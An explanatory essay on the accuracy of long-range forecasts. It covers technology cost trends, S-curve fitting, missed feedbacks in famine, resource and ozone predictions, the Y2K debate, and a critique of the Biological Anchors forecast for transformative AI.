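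The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, and in five of the six cases the middle estimates were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that new policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses aren't independent, because the same policies affected several technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* adds that no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and that the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

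In 2015, Berkeley Lab, an American research centre, surveyed experts about the future cost of wind power. Costs by 2019 and 2020 were lower than even the low estimates to which the experts gave a 10 percent chance. Over the preceding five years, the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by 35 to 46 percent per doubling, two to four times the long-term rate, so a forecaster who extended the long-term trend would also have been too pessimistic.

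### Solar panels and batteries through 2026

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast that people can now check. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and a fall of 10 percent a year implies about 22 cents by 2026, or roughly 31 cents in today's money. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reported September prices of 11 cents in China and 30 cents in the United States. A no-change forecast would have been about $1.15 in today's money, so the trend did far better in both countries. However, the 95 percent range implied by their error formula ran from about 6 cents to $1.70, so wide that prices were likely to fall inside it.

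The close match with the American price is partly luck. In *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*, Casey (2026) attributed the recent jump in import prices to new tariffs, which raise the price of a module without changing what it costs to make. American prices had passed 40 cents per watt by December, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026), although the world's factories could still make more modules than people were buying. Such a glut tends to push prices toward or below the cost of production, so the Chinese price may understate that cost. Most of these tests use prices because manufacturers rarely publish their costs.

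The average price of a battery pack rose from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF reported in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The price was still 92 percent lower than in 2010 after adjusting for inflation. Prices had fallen by about 16 percent a year up to 2025. Another year at that rate would have brought them to about $94, so the no-change forecast of $111 was much closer to the actual price.

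The rise in battery prices in 2026 doesn't by itself show that the downward trend has ended. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, blamed trade disruption and soaring demand for grid storage batteries. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) puts the rise at 23 percent for grid storage but only 2 percent for electric vehicles. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Solar costs also rose for some years before 2009. Industry experts called that rise a short-lived aberration, and prices then fell steeply. But people would probably also call a rise temporary at the start of a real break in the trend.

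### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Falling costs can continue for decades, but anything that grows by spreading through a fixed population must slow down eventually. The standard description is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

growth per period = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current size, k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. When y is much smaller than L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so growth is nearly exponential. The table compares an exponential that doubles every period with two logistic curves that have the same starting size and k.

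| Periods | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six periods, the lowest curve is only 6 percent below the exponential, so nobody can tell the three curves apart if the counts are uncertain by 10 percent. Eight periods later, the exponential is 17 times as high as the lowest curve.

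*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate, k, and very little about the ceiling, L. Three perfect measurements would be enough to find the ceiling if the process were truly logistic, but real processes need not be. If growth is exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, even unlimited perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. New products can behave like this because the enthusiasts who buy first may have little in common with the majority who determine the market's eventual size.

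When an S-curve is fitted to early data, the ceiling therefore depends mostly on noise and the choice of formula. The fitted curves also tend to level off too early. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. Sandberg and colleagues find that such forecasts usually put the bend close to the present.

In early 2020, reported COVID-19 cases were doubling every two to three days in several countries before their lockdowns, according to *Pandemic infection rates are deterministic but cannot be modeled*. At three days per doubling, cases multiply about a thousandfold in 30 days, so 100 cases become about 100,000. Extending the trend for a few weeks was well justified, because the cause was known and almost everyone could still catch the disease. There was also good reason to act early. *Challenges in control of COVID-19*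 (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) emphasises the long delay before control measures take effect, and cases growing at this rate would increase eightfold during a nine-day delay. But over 90 days, the same rate would turn 100 cases into about 100 billion, more than ten times the world's population. Growth slowed much earlier than that. Italy's doubling time rose from 6 days on March 16, a week after its lockdown began, to 20 days on March 23. Forecasters who fitted S-curves often made the opposite mistake and predicted too few cases. *Short-term real-time prediction of total number of reported COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports that growth curves for South Africa were accurate five days ahead but all too low beyond ten. One paper from July 2020 predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide, but there were at least ten times as many by the following year.

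### Predicting that a trend will bend

Easterbrook (2026), in *How fear of overpopulation transmuted to fear of underpopulation*, accuses forecasters of the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend", projecting today's trends unaltered far into the future, and gives predictions about population and oil as examples. The charge is partly right, because no quantity can grow exponentially forever in a finite world. But knowing that a trend will eventually bend is of little use to a forecaster without some idea of when.

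A prediction that a trend will end is also a forecast, so it should come with a date and a reason too. Experts who expected slower progress on energy costs were less accurate than forecasts that extended the trend. Oil also supports Easterbrook's criticism less than it seems to, because many failed predictions of peak oil came from fitting curves that peaked too early.

Solar power also provides an example for Easterbrook's side. Besides forecasting module prices, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth in solar energy use and noted that it could reach 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar still supplied less than a tenth of the world's energy in 2025, so the trend will miss by a wide margin. The International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels generating 16 percent of electricity in 2050, and it is too early to judge that figure. Farmer and Lafond's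 price trend did much better than their usage trend, even though both concerned the same technology. Module prices were not close to any limit, whereas a share of energy use cannot exceed 100 percent, and nights, storage and power grids constrain it well before that.

### Conditions for extending a trend

A forecaster needs to have measured the rate over a period that is long compared with the horizon. In its simplest form, Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error is:

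squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the typical yearly deviation from the trend, h is the horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term in the bracket accounts for chance events during the forecast period, and the second for error in the estimated rate. For a 20-year forecast, the bracket is 100 when m is 5 and about 32 when m is 33. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a deviation in one year tends to carry over into the next.

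Knowing what drives a trend adds little accuracy while conditions stay the same, as the near tie between the two laws suggests. But it helps people judge when the trend will change and which technologies will have one. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years. The cost of nuclear power in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, and for decades experts' forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, interviewed by Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, explain such differences by how complex a design is and how much customers need it customised. Solar modules are simple and standard, while a nuclear plant is complex and must be adapted to its site.

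Forecasters can use this explanation when a technology is too new to have a measured rate. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate complexity and customisation instead of predicting costs. They then used the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a likely fall in cost per doubling. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar-thermal plants, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The test is encouraging, but they already knew how those costs had turned out.

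The trend must also be far from any limit. People can sometimes check this by splitting a cost into parts. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so if the price of coal stays level, the total cannot fall below about 40 percent of its present value, even if power plants become free. Doubling the plants' efficiency, which Farmer and Lafond regard as a spectacular improvement, would lower that floor to 20 percent. Solar modules must have a floor too, set partly by materials. An expert quoted by Quartz suggested this in 2021, when a shortage of polysilicon raised solar prices. At 11 cents per watt, modules are probably much closer to that floor than they were at 82 cents, which makes the past rate of decline a less reliable guide now than it was in 2013.

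## Feedbacks that forecasters left out

A trend often changes course long before it reaches a physical limit, because the trend itself causes a response. When oil becomes expensive, companies drill for more of it, and the new supply brings the price back down. A feedback is an effect that strengthens or weakens the change that caused it. The extra drilling is a damping feedback, because it weakens the price rise. A bank run is an amplifying feedback, because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to withdraw.

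A small model shows how much a feedback can matter. Suppose a country is short of 100,000 tonnes of grain and the shortage grows by 5 percent a year:

without feedback: next year's shortage = 1.05 × this year's shortage

with feedback: next year's shortage = (1.05 + f) × this year's shortage

Here f measures how people respond to the shortage. It is negative if high prices lead farmers to plant more, and positive if hungry farmers eat the grain they had saved for seed.

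| Response to the shortage | f | Shortage after ten years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 163,000 |
| Farmers plant a little more | −0.03 | 122,000 |
| Farmers plant much more | −0.10 | 60,000 |
| Farmers eat their seed grain | +0.05 | 259,000 |

A forecaster who leaves out the strong planting response predicts a growing shortage when the shortage will shrink. If the forecaster leaves out the weak response instead, the shortage still grows, but more slowly than the forecaster predicts. Dismissing a warning therefore requires an estimate of how strong the damping feedback is, not just the knowledge that it exists.

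In a model like this one, leaving out a damping feedback makes the forecast too extreme, and leaving out an amplifying feedback makes it too mild. Both effects follow from the model's arithmetic, but past cases show which feedbacks forecasters tend to miss or misjudge.

### Malthus and the famines of the 1970s

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows geometrically, while food production grows only arithmetically. He supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, and that farmers could at best increase the harvest by its original size in each such period. At these rates, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people and ten times as much food.

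Malthus's theory included a damping feedback, in which hunger, disease and war would hold the population down, so he didn't expect these numbers to occur. But he assumed a fixed limit on how fast farm output could grow, however great the need. He also expected better-fed people to raise more children, which would use up any gain in living standards. In the industrial countries, richer families eventually had fewer children.

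In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich applied the argument to the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* quotes the original prologue, which predicted that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in that decade despite any crash programmes governments began. Ehrlich added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

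Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich had forecast. By Reason's figures, the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. Over about the same period, the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion and the calories available per person rose by more than a third, which implies that the world's food supply roughly tripled. Grain yields also roughly tripled, from 1.4 tonnes per hectare in the early 1960s to more than 4 tonnes recently, so most of the extra grain came from better harvests rather than new fields.

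Much of the early gain in Asia came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties together with fertiliser and irrigation. Traditional wheat is tall, and when heavily fertilised it fell over under the weight of its grain. Breeders in Mexico developed short, stiff plants that stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The Green Revolution was a damping feedback because the fear of hunger helped cause it. Foundations had paid for the breeding to prevent famine, and India imported thousands of tonnes of the new seed when droughts ruined its harvests.

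According to a historian's account in The Conversation, Ehrlich knew about the Green Revolution but thought it would backfire, because pesticides would ruin the environment while weeds and pests developed resistance. It was the main damping feedback, and he badly underestimated its strength, at least over the ten years he had named.

Ehrlich also underestimated how far birth rates would fall. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two today. Parents whose children are likely to survive tend to have fewer of them, and so do women with more schooling and access to contraception. Ehrlich didn't believe that higher living standards would lower the birth rate enough, as Wein recalls in *The bomb that fizzled*, and was willing to use compulsion.

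But falling birth rates can't explain why the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s didn't happen. If population growth slows from 2 percent a year to 1.8 percent, the population is only 2 percent smaller after ten years. Food production was the feedback that mattered for that prediction. Fertility mattered more for the longer-range version, because slower growth has a large effect only over several decades. At 2 percent a year, the 3.5 billion people of 1968 would have become about 11 billion by now.

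### The bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become more expensive. Simon expected people to respond to scarcity by finding new deposits, using less and inventing substitutes. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they staked $200 on each. If a metal's inflation-adjusted price changed by 25 percent between September 1980 and September 1990, for example, Simon would owe $50 for a rise and Ehrlich would owe $50 for a fall (Our World in Data, *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades*, 2025). All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

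Simon's win depended on the decade of the bet, though people often treat it as proof that he was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59.5 percent. The decade he and Simon actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

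But the 99 ten-year periods overlap heavily. The one starting in 1950, for example, shares nine years with the one starting in 1951. The record contains only about ten separate decades, and six wins in ten could be chance. The data also end in 2008, near the top of a commodity boom, and the last ten-year period was Ehrlich's best. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, the two men won about equally often.

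The long-run record is more informative. Prices of the five metals are now not much different from what they were in 1900, although the world produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. If depletion had been the main influence on prices, that much mining should have raised them a great deal. Flat prices are roughly what a strong damping feedback would produce, which supports Simon's mechanism. They also mean that a no-change forecast would have been more accurate than either man's over the century, and that the result of a ten-year bet depended mostly on booms, slumps and luck.

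Many forecasters who predicted that world oil production would soon peak missed the same feedback. The high oil prices of the 2000s made it profitable to invest in the technology that released oil from shale.

### *The Limits to Growth*

Ehrlich argued mostly in words, but in 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a forecast with its feedbacks written as equations. Their report to the Club of Rome, *The Limits to Growth*, used a computer model, later known as World3, that linked population, food production, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources.

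World3 contains feedbacks of both kinds. Factories produce machines that are used to build more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As mines run down, extracting each tonne takes more machinery, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually industry can't replace what wears out, and its output falls. Farms then lack fertiliser and equipment, food runs short and death rates rise. The damping feedbacks act late, so population and industry grow past the level that the planet can support and then collapse. The grain model above can't behave like this because its feedback acts within a year.

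The team ran the model under different assumptions. The "standard run" assumed that society would carry on as before. In that run, industrial output began to decline in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience, a website about energy and the environment. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Other runs, with early limits on population and industrial growth, stayed stable. These forecasts were conditional, as was the book's main conclusion that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if it continued unchanged.

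Critics have often said that the book predicted collapse before 2000. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, points out that none of the scenarios did. One source of the confusion is probably a table showing how long known reserves would last. If use grows at rate r, reserves that would last s years at constant use run out after:

years left = ln(1 + r × s) ÷ r

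Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at constant use, but only 21 years, until 1991, with use growing by 4.6 percent a year. The book also gave a figure of 48 years for five times the known reserves. A reader who took the 21 years as a forecast would have been badly wrong, because reserves are only the deposits that companies have already found and can mine at a profit. Companies look for more deposits as the old ones run down, and higher prices make poorer ores worth mining.

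Several researchers have since compared the scenarios with data. Turner found that data from 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared newer data with four scenarios, and two fitted best. One has twice the resources and ends in a steep decline, while the other has rapid technical progress and a milder decline. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

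These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Herrington's scenarios differ significantly only after about 2020, so earlier data can't show which one the world is following, or whether it is following any of them. S-curves have the same problem, because early growth contains little information about the ceiling. The recalibration isn't an independent test of the collapse either, because it kept the equations that produce the collapse. A fall in world industrial output over the next decade, caused by the rising cost of extracting resources, would be real evidence for the model. Continued growth would count against it, unless modellers keep changing the predicted date of the peak.

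### Amplification in the ozone layer

Forecasts of ozone loss erred in the other direction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reaction releases the atom again. Forecasters using this chemistry expected a gradual loss of several percent over many decades. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about 40 percent. The forecasters had considered reactions between gases but not those on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter and turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. The clouds amplified the ozone loss but were not strictly a feedback, since they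 form with or without it. However, less ozone also cools the stratosphere, which favours more cloud. Zimmer (1992) describes the simulations of the 1970s as wildly inaccurate but notes that their basic principle held.

### The smoke from Kuwait

The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and the astronomer Carl Sagan made the opposite mistake in 1991 by relying on an amplifying feedback that turned out to be much weaker than they expected. In the early 1980s, they and other scientists had proposed that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Burning cities would produce huge amounts of black smoke. Sunlight would heat the smoke and make it rise, a process called self-lofting. Stronger sunlight higher up would make it rise further, until it was above the rain clouds and rain could not wash it out. It could then spread around the world and block the sun for months.

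When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in early 1991, the same reasoning suggested a smaller version of this. On television that January, Sagan compared the likely effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused crop failures in Europe and North America. He wrote in a newspaper article on 30 January that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). Turco calculated that smoke would rise almost to the stratosphere and that the Middle East would cool by as much as 5 degrees Fahrenheit. The greatest worry was that a cooler Tibetan plateau would weaken the Asian monsoon, on which hundreds of millions of people depended for food.

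*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements from two research aircraft in May and June 1991. The first steps of the mechanism occurred. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight, enough to heat it at a rate of about 25 degrees Celsius per day around noon. This heating lifted some of the smoke, but the aircraft found none above 6 kilometres, less than half the height at which the stratosphere begins there. The smoke probably stayed in the air for days rather than months.

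The forecasts also used wrong inputs. The fires emitted about a twentieth of the soot that some worst-case predictions assumed. The smoke was paler than expected because it contained a lot of salt from the oil fields. Its particles attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them quickly. Firefighters put out the last well in November 1991, whereas some early estimates were that the job would take three years.

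The region did cool, at times by more than Turco's average. Zimmer reports temperatures in Kuwait as much as 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal and the coldest May on record in Bahrain. But the monsoon did not fail. British and German teams had predicted almost this outcome with more detailed models of how the smoke would spread, so the error came from one set of assumptions, not from physical reasoning in general.

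The implications of the Kuwait fires for nuclear winter are less clear. Nuclear-winter calculations had assumed that burning oil turns 3 to 10 percent of its mass into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined smoke, and 1.6 and 2.8 percent over two pools of burning oil. The pool fires are closer to what a war would produce. These measurements are a good reason to reduce the soot estimates. The height of the smoke is weaker evidence. The wells were about a kilometre apart and each gave off little heat compared with a burning city, so their smoke never got the strong initial push that the theory requires.

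Forest fires have since provided that push. In 2017, fires in British Columbia sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres, and over the next two months sunlight lifted it to 23 kilometres. After the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020, some of the smoke rose to 35 kilometres and remained detectable for at least 15 months. Self-lofting is therefore real, but the Canadian smoke disappeared about 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted, apparently because sunlight broke down the organic matter in it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* cites the smoke's shorter lifetime and the Kuwait fires as evidence against nuclear winter, without mentioning that the 2017 smoke rose as the theory predicted. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high their fires would carry it, and evidence from wildfires can't resolve either question.

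### When the warning changes the outcome

A forecast can also set off a damping feedback. A warning that leads people to prevent the danger is a self-defeating forecast. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that people change their behaviour in response to a forecast instead of a policy change.

A self-defeating forecast can be right only as a conditional forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. Ehrlich can't defend his forecast of famines in the 1970s this way, because he had said that no crash programme would prevent them. Most warnings can be defended this way, but the defence is hard to check, because the disaster doesn't happen whether people averted it or the warning was a false alarm.

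The hardest well-known case is Y2K, the "millennium bug". To save storage space, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so computers might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. Experts warned of widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and some people expected power cuts and empty shops. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs. When the date came, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption.

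Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the repairs prevented a great deal of damage, while Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. Both had a position to defend, since Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and the economist John Quiggin had written sceptical articles before the event. But both cite evidence that others can assess.

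The most direct evidence comes from engineers who set the clocks forward on systems not yet repaired. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. These tests show that some dangerous faults existed, but not how common they were, because people retell the dramatic results and forget the dull ones. In a fuller count, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About 4 percent of those 83, or three or four controllers, had a fault.

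The most frightening scenario, in which chips built into lifts, pipelines and power stations would all fail together, was largely a false alarm. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), experts in early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of such chips to fail, but by the end of that year tests had reduced the estimate to 0.001 percent. With about 7 billion chip-based systems then in use, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. The drop came from better measurement rather than repairs, because the estimate was of how many chips had the fault in the first place.

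Places that prepared little offer another comparison, similar to a control group. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the same Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy. Quiggin notes that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. The many small American firms that had not prepared also had no serious trouble.

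The comparison is imperfect. In *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, Goodwin explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for Italy covered only the running costs of its coordinating office. Thomas cites an estimate of $2.5 billion for the whole country, or $97 per telephone line compared with $195 in the United States. Latecomers also got corrected software and cheap repair tools from those who had started early, and some turned their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if copying others worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is fair advice for one country, but not every country could have followed it, because somebody had to write the corrections first. Even so, half the American effort was apparently enough in Italy, and even less was enough in Eastern Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only an all-out effort prevented disaster.

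Many programs handle future dates, so some Y2K faults appeared before 2000. The consulting firm Gartner expected about 35 percent of all failures to occur during 1999. Quiggin argues that because no critical system failed that year, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, but this is unconvincing because people were making repairs in the meantime. In surveys, over 70 percent of American companies said they had already had Y2K faults, which the public had hardly noticed. So the faults were common, and most were easy to fix once they appeared.

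A few faults that escaped repair caused harm. A computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until a health visitor saw that unusually many babies had the condition. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, writes that The Gambia also had major problems on the night the date changed.

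Quiggin's alternative was to "fix on failure" wherever a breakdown would be tolerable. Checking a system in advance is worthwhile if:

chance of a fault × extra damage from finding it late > cost of checking

Suppose the chance is 5 percent. If an office computer would cause $200 of trouble, the expected loss is $10, and a $50 check is a waste. If the same fault would stop a supermarket chain's tills and cost $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed repair, and Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how many systems were of each type.

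Organisations could have kept unrepaired copies of a random sample of their systems, run them with the date set to 2000, and added up the damage that each fault would have caused. Governments never published such a measurement. Australia's 17-page report on about A$12 billion of spending did not attempt to compare costs with benefits. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind.

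## Right about the direction, wrong about the date or the form

When a predicted disaster doesn't arrive, its forecasters can say, as the Y2K consultants did, that people prevented it. They can also say that it is still coming and only the date was wrong. This second defence has some support when the forecast is about exponential growth, because the direction of such growth is much easier to predict than the date on which it will reach a given level.

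### Why dates are fragile

If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, then:

years to threshold = log(required level ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The formula for how far ahead weather can be forecast has the same form, except that the growing quantity is the forecast's error. If growth continues, a quantity with any growth factor above 1 eventually reaches the threshold, so a forecaster can get the direction right while knowing very little about the rate.

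The predicted date for reaching a threshold depends on the growth rate. Suppose the threshold is a trillion (10¹²) times the current level. If the quantity grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is about 12 years. For a threshold only ten times the current level, the waits would be about 1.8 years and one year. An error in the growth rate changes the wait by the same proportion at any distance, so the error in years is larger for more distant thresholds.

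Errors in the threshold affect the forecast less. A forecaster who sets the threshold a thousand times too high will predict a date only three years too late at the faster rate and about five years too late at the slower one.

### The Biological Anchors forecast

Both growth rates come from a dispute over a forecast of human-level AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report known as Biological Anchors. Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has summarised the report's parts.

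Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used six comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation is needed to produce it. The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts those performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming the average ancestor had the brainpower of a tiny worm. The genome anchor assumes a model with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a neural network with the brain's processing power, and differ in how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. This "horizon" ranges from one second to about 30 years, and a longer one increases the computation needed for training.

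| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Years from 2020 at 2.4 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 13 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 24 | 9 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 26 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 37 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 47 | 17 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was too low. The last two columns apply the formula above, starting from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

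The growth rate of 2.4 comes from Cotra's assumptions about three trends. From 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers call the combined measure "effective compute" and, as Epoch AI explains, an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation counts as doubling it.

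Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's median requirement as 10³⁵ operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. If the number of operations grows 2.4-fold a year, reaching that level takes about 32 years, which leads to 2052. The full model's median was also 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The exact match is partly luck, because the full model also included a burst of spending before 2025 and later limits on the trends.

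### One bad parameter?

In a 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model, John Crox compared assumptions like these with measured trends. Alexander discusses the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. The table compares Cotra's long-run rates with those Crox took from Epoch AI's data.

| Growth factor per year | Cotra | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 1.87 | 3.6 |
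| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Years for twelve powers of ten | 32 | 12 |

Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that is Epoch AI's figure for computation alone. Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.4-fold a year, so the forecast was further off than Alexander implies.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, starting from a single study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved about every 16 months, a growth factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. By the simple formula, that adjustment alone delayed the forecast by about eight years. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research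 found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress had received the least time of any part of the model.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one badly estimated parameter, algorithmic progress, spoiled the date. The arithmetic supports this only in part, because it suggests that algorithmic progress was not the only serious error. Correcting only that parameter shortens the wait from 32 years to 16, and correcting only computation shortens it to 18, though the second comparison is a little unfair to Cotra because the rate of 1.87 leaves out the expected burst of spending before 2025.

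The new growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the estimated computation needed for full automation by nearly four orders of magnitude. Crox made this cut after judging that existing AI could already do a small share of AI research.

Researchers also disagree about the corrected figure for algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, which range from about 3× to 4× a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This estimate is higher partly because it includes improvements made after a model's main training. If those rates also applied to the most advanced models, which is doubtful, effective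 compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude in five to seven years.

Other people's inputs push the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gives about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses inputs from "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. With Cotra's own inputs, the chance is above 50 percent. The superforecasters evidently didn't rely on the model much, because their median answer was 3.75 percent when they were asked directly in a survey.

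### Whether the anchors had any hold on reality

Yudkowsky rejected the method. He argued that engineers use computation so differently from brains or evolution that the amounts need not have any fixed relation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to appear once computers can draw 20 watts. Defenders of the anchors reply that AI has improved fairly steadily as developers used more computation, which isn't true of electrical power as such. That is a good reason to measure progress in computation, but it doesn't show that human-level AI will arrive when computers can match the amount a brain uses.

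In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph identified a more specific weakness. Cotra assumed that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. This figure was based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. But even at Cotra's slow rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years, so using the same estimate for 2000, 2020 and 2040 must be badly wrong for at least some of those dates.

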